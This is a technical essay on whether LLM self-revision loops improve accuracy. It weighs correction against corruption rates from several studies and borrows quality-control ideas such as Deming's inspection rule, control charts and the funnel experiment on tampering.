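Earlier papers had reported large gains from such loops, and Huang and colleagues also reproduced them by using a different stopping rule. The program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising as soon as the answer was right. Under this rule, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 195.

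That second result is not evidence that GPT-4 can correct itself. The answer key stops the model from revising right answers, so γ is zero by construction and accuracy can't fall. Any revision that reaches the right answer counts as a gain, whether or not the model understood its mistake. Random guessing would also score well. On the common-sense questions, which have five options each, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with at most two revisions guided by the key. Random guesses among the four remaining options, checked against the key, would find the right answer within two tries half of the time and raise accuracy to about 88%.

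A user who has the answer key doesn't need the model's answer, so the experiment is better read as an estimate of what revision could achieve with a perfect checker. On some tasks a developer can come close to one, for instance by running a good set of tests.

Reitich later worked out what the published totals imply. Nine answers were wrong before the model revised its work unaided, and one round of revision left it with eight fewer right answers. The model therefore corrected between zero and nine answers and spoiled between eight and 17, so its correction rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. In the run with the answer key, no right answer could change, so Reitich could tell that the gain of four came from exactly four corrections.

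Huang and colleagues found another problem in how researchers had measured gains. In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write text that includes a given list of concepts. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt described the task's requirements more clearly than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. A developer should therefore try moving the reviewer's instructions into the original request before adding a revision loop.

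These models are now three years old, and their error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would do. But a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 answers right before revision, so revising could fix at most nine and could spoil as many as 191.

### The same model with different inputs

Reitich's experiments show how much a model's correction and corruption rates depend on the input it receives. In one experiment, a model answered 500 arithmetic problems, then solved each one again after reading another model's worked solution. Llama 3.2 and Mistral, two open models, took turns in the two roles.

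| | Llama 3.2 reads Mistral's solution | Mistral reads Llama 3.2's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 419 of 500 (83.8%) | 173 of 500 (34.6%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Right after | 337 of 500 (67.4%) | 426 of 500 (85.2%) |

Llama was better at arithmetic than Mistral, and Mistral's solutions led it to wrong answers on more than a quarter of the problems it had solved alone. Llama's help improved Mistral's results greatly, but only to 85.2%, barely above the 83.8% that Llama scored alone. A developer with both models could therefore have used only Llama and made one call instead of three.

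Reitich then looked at programming. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection, and 357 passed their tests. Reitich asked the same model to revise these 357 programs, without telling it that they worked. Llama broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. When the request also included material that Mistral had generated for the task, Llama broke 100, or 28%. The task, program, instruction and tests were the same in both runs. Llama broke 83 programs only with the extra material and 11 only without it.

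This experiment measures only the harm, because every program it revised was correct at the start. The other 603 programs had failed their tests, and the extra material may have helped to repair those. To avoid lowering the total number of correct programs, revision would have to repair at least 28 of the 603 (about 5%) without the extra material and at least 100 (about 17%) with it. A developer who adds context to a revision prompt should therefore test it on correct work as well as incorrect work.

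The mix of tasks also affects how well the rates predict accuracy. Rates from one sample of arithmetic problems predicted accuracy on a fresh sample with an average error below one percentage point when Llama's solutions went to Mistral. When Reitich changed the mix so that all the problems had the same depth of nesting, the average error grew to seven points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced it to under four points.

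This suggests revising only the kinds of task where the formula predicts a gain. Reitich tried this with a different operation, in which a second model chose between two candidate answers to a grade-school mathematics problem. This raised accuracy on problems of up to five sentences but lowered it on longer ones, from 53.7% to 51.5%. For the longer problems, the estimated corruption rate was 7.5% and the correction rate 4%. They also had the lowest starting accuracy, so a low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee that a second step will help. The evidence is weak because there were only 134 longer problems and Reitich chose sentence count after looking at six features.

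Agents often chain several steps, and the obvious way to predict the result is to multiply the transition rates of one step by those of the next. Reitich tested this on a chain in which Mistral answered, answered again after seeing Llama's solution, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to verify and fix. Within each sample of problems, the predicted transition rates were off by two to six percentage points on average, and by as much as 13 in one group of tasks. The method assumes that the next step is equally likely to correct any wrong answer, whatever its history. This was roughly true here, but a longer chain needs its own end-to-end test.

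### Newer models and a more careful prompt

All the models in Reitich's experiments are small by 2026 standards. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested more capable ones, including several reasoning models, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-step common-sense reasoning questions. They independently arrived at the same break-even condition and describe the loop in control-engineering terms, with the model as both the machine and the controller that adjusts it.

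Of the seven models tested, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy from repeated revision and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6. Accuracy did not change for o4-mini and fell for the other four, including GPT-5. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily safer to put in a revision loop, and o3-mini, which gained the most, was far from the strongest of the seven.

Liu and Meng found that a corruption rate of 0.5% separated the models that revision harmed from those it did not. This threshold is not universal, because the break-even corruption rate depends on the model's accuracy. With a correction rate of 10%, the break-even rate is 0.53% at 95% accuracy and 6.7% at 60% accuracy. A boundary near 0.5% is therefore about what the formula predicts for models that already answer most questions correctly, and seven models are too few to locate it precisely.

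They also tried to lower the corruption rate with a prompt that told the model to verify its answer before changing anything. With this prompt, the corruption rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 2% to zero, and revising raised its score by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. A corruption rate of 2% can't lower the score by more than two points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds. The prompt made hardly any difference to models that already rarely spoiled right answers.

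This is good evidence that spoiled answers caused the loss, because the loss disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt. But a gain of 0.2 points is small for several extra calls per question. The new prompt stopped the model from spoiling answers but didn't make it much better at finding its mistakes. Liu and Meng think raising the correction rate probably requires training, though their experiment with prompts doesn't test this.

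Zhang's experiments on the wording of the revision request are consistent with this. Eleven models revised the same first answers to reading questions under five different instructions, all of which lowered accuracy on average. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and instructions that pushed the model harder to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Across Zhang's full set of models, the effect of revision depended heavily on the task. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Huang and colleagues' title was therefore too broad, even if it described their own results well.

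Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide whether to revise an answer, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For one Qwen model on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For another Qwen model on the causal questions, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish in every case that the test questions were separate from those used to tune the classifier. The results do show that a selective rule needs to be compared with both never revising and always revising.

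### Another round or another vote

Even a revision that improves the answers may be a poor use of computation. The model could instead answer the question several times from scratch, and the program could take the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, doesn't require the model to judge anything, because the program only counts the answers.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the majority of three is right 65% of the time and the majority of nine 73%. Voting lowers accuracy when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives that wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the majority of nine is right only 27% of the time. In practice, wrong answers are often scattered over many values, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes.

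Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate on the full set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, counting every response each method used. In the debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's answers before answering again.

| Responses per problem | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

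The debate did better than a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time. But a second round of debate did not raise accuracy further, and voting among six or nine independent answers was more accurate than a debate that used the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues argue that the debate worked mainly as an indirect form of voting.

Revision by a single model did worse still. The loop uses three calls for one round and five for two, because the model writes a review before each new answer. GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two, while a vote among three independent answers reached 82.5%. The two experiments used slightly different versions of GPT-3.5, but that could hardly account for a gap of seven points. Counting calls also understates the compute a loop uses, because the model must reread its draft and the review in later calls.

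Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but hard for essays or changes to a large program, where two correct versions may share hardly a line. The model can instead generate several versions and pick one, but this relies on its weak judgment. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) measured the loss on 86 problems from a US mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each by GPT-5.4-mini. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, and the model picked a right one on 41.9%, so it passed over a right answer on about one problem in eight. Picking still recovered 36% of the possible gain over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right on about 35% of the problems.

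The case for revision is stronger when it uses new information, such as an error message from a failed test, that a fresh attempt wouldn't have. Revision also makes sense when an agent has spent two hours building a system and may have only one bad line to fix, because starting again eight times would be wasteful. Without new information, a reflection loop has to do better than a vote among a few independent answers produced with the same amount of compute.

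### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories have an older version of this problem. Rework can damage a rejected part, and an inspector who rejects sound parts sends them for needless rework. Quality engineering researchers have therefore studied inspection error and rework together, as in Taşeli's (2004) master's thesis, *The Effects of Inspection Error and Rework on Quality Loss*. But the best-known rule for deciding whether to inspect leaves out both inspection error and damage from rework.

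W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who did most to spread Shewhart's methods, described the rule in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it for a factory that buys parts. Let q be the share of parts that are faulty, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a faulty part. In this example, a faulty part always makes the finished product fail its final test, a sound part never does, and the factory has spare parts to replace faulty ones.

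Inspecting a part costs k₁, and leaving it uninspected costs q × k₂ on average. The factory should therefore inspect every part if q is greater than k₁/k₂, and none if q is smaller. This rule is called all-or-none because inspecting only some of the parts costs a weighted average of the two amounts, which is never less than the smaller one.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would break even if 1% of the circuits were bad (0.30/30). Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting nearly $0.30 on each circuit, or almost $18 on a television with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking would break even at an error rate of 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%,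 so the store should have checked every transaction.

The rule changes when the inspector makes mistakes. Let m be the miss rate, f the false-alarm rate, and k₃ the cost of dealing with a false alarm. Inspection now prevents only a share 1 − m of the escaped faults, and it adds the cost of false alarms on the sound items. It pays when

q(1 − m)k₂ > k₁ + (1 − q)f k₃

or, rearranged,

q > (k₁ + f k₃) / ((1 − m)k₂ + f k₃)

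For a perfect inspector, m and f are zero and the condition reduces to Deming's. If each false alarm costs the department store $5 of a clerk's time, the workshop's 20% miss rate and 2% false-alarm rate raise the break-even fault rate from 0.05% to 0.09%. Checking everything is still just worthwhile. The Sandia inspectors' 15% miss rate and 35% false-alarm rate raise it to 0.47%, so the store should check nothing. Those inspectors miss fewer mistakes, but dealing with their false alarms would cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

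In a reflection loop a false alarm can do worse than waste time, because the revision may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Here q is 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong. If k₁ is the cost of one round of checking and revising, and k₂ is the cost of a wrong answer that reaches the user, the round pays when

(1 − p)c − pγ > k₁/k₂

The left-hand side is the change in accuracy given at the start of this section. If revision fixed every wrong answer and spoiled no right ones, c would be 1 and γ would be 0, and the condition would again be Deming's.

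Suppose a round of revision costs $0.10 per question and a wrong answer costs $20. Revision must then raise accuracy by at least half a percentage point to cover its cost. If it corrects 30% of wrong answers (c = 0.30) and spoils 5% of right ones (γ = 0.05), a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains nine points, worth $1.80 per question. A model that starts at 85% gains only a quarter of a point, worth $0.05, which is less than the round costs. A model that starts at 90% loses 1.5 points, which adds $0.30 per question in errors to the $0.10 cost of the round.

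This calculation treats a spoiled answer as no worse than one that was wrong from the start. It may well be worse if people trust checked work more. Zhang's version adds a separate weight for this, so a developer can count one spoiled answer as, say, three missed corrections. With that weight and the same two rates, revision would stop being worthwhile once accuracy reached 67%, even if it were free.

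Deming's rule also assumes a stable process. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's fault rate hasn't changed. An agent's tasks vary so much that a single decision about revision would be wrong for some of them, and a new version of the model can change p, c and γ all at once. Developers therefore need to run revision on a marked sample from time to time, whether they have switched it off or left it on.

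## Telling a real fault from chance variation

A developer who marks a sample of revised answers every week will get a different result each time, even if nothing about the loop has changed. Investigating every difference would waste her time on causes that don't exist, but she would miss a real fault if she ignored them all. Shewhart drew the first control chart in 1924 to deal with this problem.

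### A control chart for a reflection loop

Suppose a loop handles 200 answers a day and usually revises 8% of them, which is 16. By chance alone it might revise 12 on Monday and 21 on Tuesday. A control chart plots each day's rate in order, with a line at the usual rate and a limit three standard deviations away on either side. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from an English health service trust, gives the formula for a proportion. With r for the usual rate and n for the number of answers that day, the limits are

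r ± 3√(r(1 − r)/n)

Here the standard deviation is √(0.08 × 0.92/200), or 1.92 percentage points, so the limits are about 2.2% and 13.8%. Any count from 5 to 27 revisions falls within these limits.

Limits narrower than three standard deviations would raise too many false alarms. If the true rate stays at 8%, chance alone puts a day outside the three-standard-deviation limits about once in 330 days, compared with about once in 20 days for limits at two standard deviations.

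The wide limits make the chart slow to reveal small changes. If the true rate jumps to 20%, the first day's result will almost certainly fall outside the limits. If it rises only to 12%, each day has about a 22% chance of crossing the limit, so detection takes four or five days on average. SPC for Excel's *Over-controlling a Process* (2006) defends this trade-off, arguing that an investigation takes time and energy, so people should be fairly sure there is something to find. Many users also treat a run of about eight points on the same side of the center line as a signal, which catches small shifts sooner.

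The developer has to estimate the usual rate from past data. *VSCOUT* (2026), a paper on detecting outliers, describes the standard procedure as a retrospective stage followed by live monitoring. The developer might take a month of records, investigate any odd days, leave out those with a known cause, and calculate the limits from the rest. The limits also depend on the number of answers that day. With 50 answers, they are 0% and 19.5%, so a rate of 15% doesn't call for an investigation.

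The formula assumes the answers are independent. If one customer uploads 40 nearly identical files, the loop may revise all of them or none, and the daily rate will vary much more than the formula predicts. The developer can then calculate the limits from the day-to-day variation she observes instead.

### What a point outside the limits means

A rate above 13.8% justifies looking for a specific cause, but it doesn't identify the cause or show that the answers have got worse. The company may have switched to a new model, customers may be sending harder tasks, the test environment may be broken and failing everything, or the checker may have become better at finding real errors. Until the developer knows which of these happened, she has no reason to make the checker stricter or more lenient. A rate below 2.2% also justifies looking for a cause, because the checker may have stopped working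 and be passing everything.

A point inside the limits doesn't show that the answers are good, because the limits are calculated from the loop's own past results, not from what users need. A loop that revises 8% of its answers every day and makes half of those worse is stable. To improve it, the developer would have to change the loop itself, for example by giving it better tests. The revision rate can also stay at 8% while the correction and corruption rates change, so she should also chart the accuracy of a marked sample.

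Even a correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it, and agents often don't. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks from industrial quality improvement, in which an early result determines whether a later analysis is valid. For instance, a capability index measures how well a process meets its specification, and is meaningless if the process is unstable. In paired versions of the same decision, the data either allowed the agent to continue or required it to stop or change course. The agents correctly continued 92% of the time, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time. In 174 of the errors, the agent reported the right diagnostic value and then ran the analysis that this value ruled out.

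That scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). Telling the agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the task raised the top-ranked agent's correct stops from 23% to 79%, but lowered its correct continuations from 82% to 67%. A developer who wants an alarm to halt the loop would do better to build the halt into the surrounding program than to leave the decision to the agent.

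### When the process is supposed to change

Fixed limits suit a process that should stay the same, but an agent with a memory should change as it learns. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applied Shewhart's method to a simulated group of five agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The agents asked each other questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions kept changing, so the agents had to update what they had stored.

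The researchers reduced the group's behaviour at each step to a single number and plotted it on a chart. When they fixed the chart's limits using steps 100 to 300, it later raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only adapting to new facts. When the researchers instead recalculated the limits each time from the previous 200 steps, most of these false alarms disappeared.

Moving limits can also hide a slow decline. Suppose the revision rate in the earlier example rises by a tenth of a percentage point every day because the model's work is getting worse. An average over the last 30 days would lag the rate by only about one and a half points, so the rate would seldom cross limits set nearly six points from that average. Fixed limits would almost certainly trigger an alarm within about two months. For a loop whose standard of work shouldn't change, it is safer to keep the limits fixed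 and reset them only after a deliberate change, such as a new model.

### Deming's funnel experiment

Tampering means adjusting a stable process in response to chance variation. Deming demonstrated its effects with a funnel, a marble and a target drawn on paper. He credited the experiment to Lloyd Nelson, a statistician at the Nashua Corporation, as Georgantzas and Orsini point out in *Tampering Dynamics*. The Deming Institute credits Deming with devising it.

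A person drops the marble through the funnel, and it rolls a little way in a random direction before it stops. The aim is to make it stop as close to the target as possible. The person repeats this many times under each of four rules:

1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. After each drop, move the funnel from its present position by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction.
3. After each drop, put the funnel on the other side of the target, as far from it as the marble landed.
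4. After each drop, put the funnel over the place where the marble stopped.

Rule 2 can move a correctly placed funnel off target, even though the rule looks sensible. If the funnel is over the target and the marble stops 3 cm to the right, the person moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. But the 3 cm came entirely from the marble's random roll, which won't repeat itself. The next marble starts 3 cm to the left of the target and rolls randomly from there.

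The effect of each rule follows from a short calculation. It is enough to consider the left-right direction, because the other works the same way. Let f_k be the funnel's position at drop k, measured from the target, and e_k the random roll. The rolls are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The marble stops at

z_k = f_k + e_k

Under Rule 1, f_k is always zero, so the variance of the stopping point is σ².

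Rule 2 moves the funnel to f_k − z_k, which is −e_k. The next marble therefore stops at

z_(k+1) = e_(k+1) − e_k

Under Rule 2, the marble's position relative to the target is the difference between two independent rolls, so its variance doubles to 2σ². The standard deviation therefore grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%. SPC for Excel's simulation of 100 drops under each rule produced a circle about 41% larger under Rule 2, consistent with this calculation.

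Rule 3 moves the funnel to −z_k, so

z_(k+1) = e_(k+1) − z_k

If the marble stops 10 cm to the right of the target, the next one starts 10 cm to the left of it, so the marbles swing from side to side. The swings tend to grow because every drop adds another random roll and nothing pulls the marbles back towards the target. After k drops the variance is kσ².

Under Rule 4, the next marble starts where the last one stopped:

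z_(k+1) = z_k + e_(k+1)

This is a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. Its variance is also kσ², but the marble wanders instead of swinging. A random walk on a flat surface eventually comes back near its starting point, although the average wait is infinite. SPC for Excel therefore goes too far in stating that the marble will never return.

| Rule | Variance at drop k | Standard deviation at drop 100, if σ is 1 cm |
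|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave the funnel alone | σ² | 1 cm |
| 2. Compensate from the last position | 2σ² (from the second drop) | 1.4 cm |
| 3. Compensate from the target | kσ² | 10 cm |
| 4. Aim at the last landing point | kσ² | 10 cm |

Georgantzas and Orsini give everyday examples of the rules. People who reset a conference room's thermostat according to how the room feels when they come in are following Rule 2. A price war resembles Rule 3. The game in which children whisper a story around a circle follows Rule 4, because each child repeats the last version without reference to the original. SPC for Excel describes a chemical plant operator who measured the moisture in dried resin every two hours and adjusted the dryer whenever the reading differed from the 0.2% target. These adjustments made the moisture vary more.

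A developer could do the same to the loop with the 8% revision rate by changing the checker's strictness every evening to offset that day's departure from 8%. If each change has exactly the effect she intends, the standard deviation of the daily rate rises from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. About one day in 30 then falls outside the original limits, instead of one in 330, and she would look for a fault when her own adjustments were causing the extra variation.

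### When adjusting helps

Pyzdek, in *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, writes that adjusting a controlled process always increases its variation. The funnel calculation supports this only if each error is independent of the last. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that such independence is uncommon in the continuous process industries, which make products like chemicals in an unbroken flow. Those industries had used active adjustment with excellent results for decades.

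Drift is the simplest case in which adjustment helps. Suppose part of a saw slips steadily, making each board 1 mm longer than the one before, on top of random scatter with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Without adjustment, the 20th board will be about 20 mm too long. Under Rule 2, the boards stay about 1 mm too long on average, and the standard deviation rises to 1.4 mm, a small increase compared with the drift it removes.

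Adjustment can also help without a steady drift, if neighbouring errors resemble each other. Let V be the variance of the errors when nobody adjusts anything, and φ the correlation between one error and the next. Rule 2 still leaves the difference between two successive errors, and the variance of that difference is

2V(1 − φ)

With no correlation, the variance under Rule 2 is 2V, as in the funnel experiment. With a correlation of 0.5, it is V, so Rule 2 makes no difference. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.4V, so Rule 2 removes 60% of the variance.

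A more careful operator would offset only the part of the last error that is likely to recur, which is φ times its size. The variance is then V(1 − φ²), which is never more than V. At a correlation of φ = 0.3, full compensation raises the variance by 40%, while partial compensation lowers it by 9%.

Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues tried this approach at a General Electric plant that made polymer resin in batches (*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, 1992). Each batch left some material behind in the reactor, and the plant reused its solvents, so an error in one batch partly carried over into the next. The researchers estimated that with a fixed dose of catalyst, the typical error in viscosity over 106 batches would have been 6.00 units. Skilled operators who adjusted the dose by judgment had kept it to 4.15. Setting the dose by a rule based on the previous batch's viscosity and dose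 would have reduced it to an estimated 2.96.

After the plant adopted the rule and a monitoring chart, the standard deviation of the viscosity fell by 35%. The chart tracked the process while the rule adjusted it, and alarms led staff to a faulty catalyst valve and a problem with heat transfer. The adjustments kept the viscosity near its target in the meantime, but they could not repair the valve.

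Vander Wiel and colleagues say that adjustment succeeds only if past data predict future performance and someone can adjust a variable that has a predictable effect. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, likewise argue that the best scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds, and what errors and adjustments cost.

A reflection loop that answers unrelated questions in separate sessions often fails the first condition, because an error on one question predicts little about the next. It may meet this condition within a long session, because an agent that misreads a specification at the start will probably repeat the mistake. The second condition is harder to meet. Adding a gallon of catalyst has a roughly known effect on viscosity, but adding a sentence to a prompt may also change the model's answers to questions it used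 to get right.

CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system at Massachusetts General Hospital in which agents repeatedly revised their own instructions for detecting symptoms in clinical text. The share of true cases they found swung between 100% and zero from one revision to the next. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, brain fog after COVID, which had a prevalence of 3%. At one point the system was 95% accurate on brain fog but did not find a single case.

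The researchers then added a second agent to monitor and steer the process. When the system became too cautious, this agent pushed it to report more cases, but the system overcorrected and the swings got larger. Letting the process run to the end and then choosing the best version from all the rounds worked much better.

CLAI's account doesn't mention the funnel, but the comparison seems apt, because each rewrite responded to the latest result and made the next one more extreme. Such overreaction would be more likely when cases are rare. In a test set of 200 records with six cases of brain fog, a single case changes the detection rate by 17 percentage points. But chance alone could hardly move the rate from 100% to zero, so the rewrites must have caused much of the swing. Choosing the best version afterwards avoids this overreaction, but that version's score will be partly luck, so a developer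 should measure it again on new records.

### People and models revising under the same conditions

When a model revises a single answer, the second answer may likewise differ from the first only by chance. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by giving people and five language models the same two-step task. Each answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and a short explanation, and could keep or change that answer. They received no other information.

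One task was to read 908 film reviews and guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. Another was to read 709 mathematics questions, each with a chosen answer that could be wrong, and pick which of four explanations led to that answer. About four or five non-expert online workers in India answered each item. This table shows the results when the workers and the models revised their own answers. Film ratings are scored by mean squared error, where lower is better.

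| | Explanations, right before → after | Film ratings, error before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 83.0% → 88.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% → 74.3% | 1.76 → 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% → 77.5% | 2.01 → 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 1.79 → 1.94 |

People improved on both tasks. The models barely changed on the explanations, and all five got worse at film ratings.

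To test whether seeing the first answer made a difference, the researchers also had each model answer everything a second time without seeing it, and repeated the comparison ten times. On the explanations, four of the five models did about as well when they simply answered again as when they revised, and Claude did two percentage points worse when it saw its earlier answer. On the film ratings, seeing the earlier answer raised every model's error, by 8% to 29%.

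Tao and colleagues' third task had 250 questions about the order of events. Claude scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% when it answered afresh. By the paper's own statistics, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise from variation between runs, yet Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly from revision on this task. The gain is small, and it is the only significant one in 15 comparisons.

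Part of the decline on film ratings came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When a neutral prompt asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, models revised far less and the decline was smaller. Tao and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from models drifting towards a default rating, but acknowledge that their data also fit other explanations.

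The human results need caution too. On film ratings, people started with a larger error than any of the models, so they had more room to improve, and after revising they were still less accurate than four of the five models had been at first. Having more room to improve doesn't account for the explanation task, where people started level with Claude and gained five points while Claude lost ground. But the study has no equivalent test of people answering afresh, which would be hard to run because people remember what they wrote. Some of their gain may have come from practice or simply from a second look.

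The models showed some ability to distinguish their wrong explanations from their right ones, changing wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, depending on the model. Fixing the errors was harder. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, Mistral and Llama corrected about 17% of them, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Random guessing among the three remaining options would correct 33%.

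Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models on the explanations, five times each. After revision, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. The first drop is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs, but the second is probably real. There is therefore no sign that revision had started to help newer models on this task. However, neither model is current any longer, and the researchers did not report their results on film ratings.

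Tao and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these results that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer without outside information. A chess player who thinks for another minute may find a better move without learning anything new about the position. Taking a vote among a model's own answers often raises accuracy, also without outside information. In other experiments, some models, including o3-mini, have gained from unaided revision. It is safer to conclude that a second attempt often amounts to another draw from the same distribution. A developer can test this by comparing revised answers with fresh ones.

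Tao and colleagues don't mention the funnel, so any parallel with it is an inference. On the explanation task, revision mostly resembled Rule 1, with the second answer like another marble dropped through an unmoved funnel. The film ratings match Rule 2 poorly, because a person using the funnel can measure how far the marble missed and in which direction, while a model revising a rating has neither measurement. Rule 4 may describe an agent that keeps rewriting its summary without returning to the source, so that each version starts from the last one's mistakes. Most reflection loops show the model the original question in every round, which should limit this drift.

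### Overshoot and oscillation

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a reflection loop in terms of control theory, the engineering of systems, such as thermostats and autopilots, that measure their output and correct it. The language model is the machine under control, an error detector is the sensor, and the correction prompt is the controller's signal. The detector computes an error score between 0 and 1 from the agreement among five separate solutions, the model's stated confidence, and a check that each step follows from the one before.

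A heating system overshoots when the room gets hotter than the set temperature, and oscillates when the room swings between too hot and too cold. Wu and colleagues apply both terms to a program that revises answers. They count an overshoot when a revision raises the error score by more than 0.1, and the program then restores the previous version. They count an oscillation when an answer changes and then changes back in the next round, and the program then returns the version with the lowest error score.

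They tested this with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | Overshoot | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – | – |
| "Please reconsider" | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Vote among five answers | 67.5% | – | – |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |

CyberCorrect was clearly more accurate than the vote on these tasks, but it used nearly 15 calls per task, three times as many. Without the step that restores earlier versions, its accuracy fell to 77.1% and overshoot rose to 15.6%. Keeping old versions adds little overhead and seems worth copying. CyberCorrect also did better than other revision methods on two public sets of questions, but Wu and colleagues don't report how voting did on those questions.

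The 22.7% overshoot rate is the share of tasks in which the detector's score rose, though Wu and colleagues take it to mean that nearly one correction in four made the output worse. The score agreed fairly well with human judgments of severity on a sample of 100 tasks, with a correlation of 0.71. But the program also uses this score to decide when to undo a revision, so a low overshoot rate is weak evidence that the program spoils few right answers. Measuring the corruption rate against known answers would show how often it does.

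Oscillation can occur without feedback. Suppose a model draws each answer independently and is right 58.4% of the time on every question. The chance of a right answer, then a wrong one, then a right one is 0.584 × 0.416 × 0.584, or about 14%, close to the 14.5% oscillation rate for the "please reconsider" prompt. Real questions differ in difficulty, which would lower the calculated figure, while repeated wrong answers would raise it. Oscillation at this rate is therefore not enough to show that a loop is unstable in the engineering sense.

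It also doesn't match Rule 3, where the marble lands further and further from the target, because an answer that alternates between two options doesn't become more wrong each time. Wu and colleagues don't make the comparison with the funnel themselves. They say they use control theory as a vocabulary for design and don't prove that their loop is stable.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more exact account of stability in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They treat the error at each step as a multiple of the previous error plus new noise. Old errors fade if the multiplier is smaller than one in size and can grow if it is larger. Rules 3 and 4 are on the boundary, with multipliers of −1 and +1. Cai and colleagues present the equation as a way of thinking about multi-step reasoning, and don't claim that anyone has measured such a multiplier in a language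 model.

They also point out that drawing more answers reduces random scatter but leaves any systematic error that the answers share. A developer can check for both kinds of error by running a failed task ten times from scratch. If the model fails only once or twice, rewriting the prompt to fix that failure would probably be tampering. If it makes the same mistake all ten times, drawing more answers won't help, and the prompt, the specification or the model needs attention.

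## Deciding what to check against, and at what point in the work

A model that makes the same mistake on every attempt may have started from a bad specification or a bad input. A check at the end catches the mistake only if the checker knows what to look for, and by then the model has done the work. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who helped develop Toyota's production methods, wanted factories to look for causes like these before work began.

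### Shingo's kinds of inspection

Shingo distinguished errors from defects, as Grout and Downs explain in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*. In one of his examples, a worker assembling a device with two buttons has to put a spring under each. Forgetting a spring is an error, but it becomes a defect only if nobody corrects it in time.

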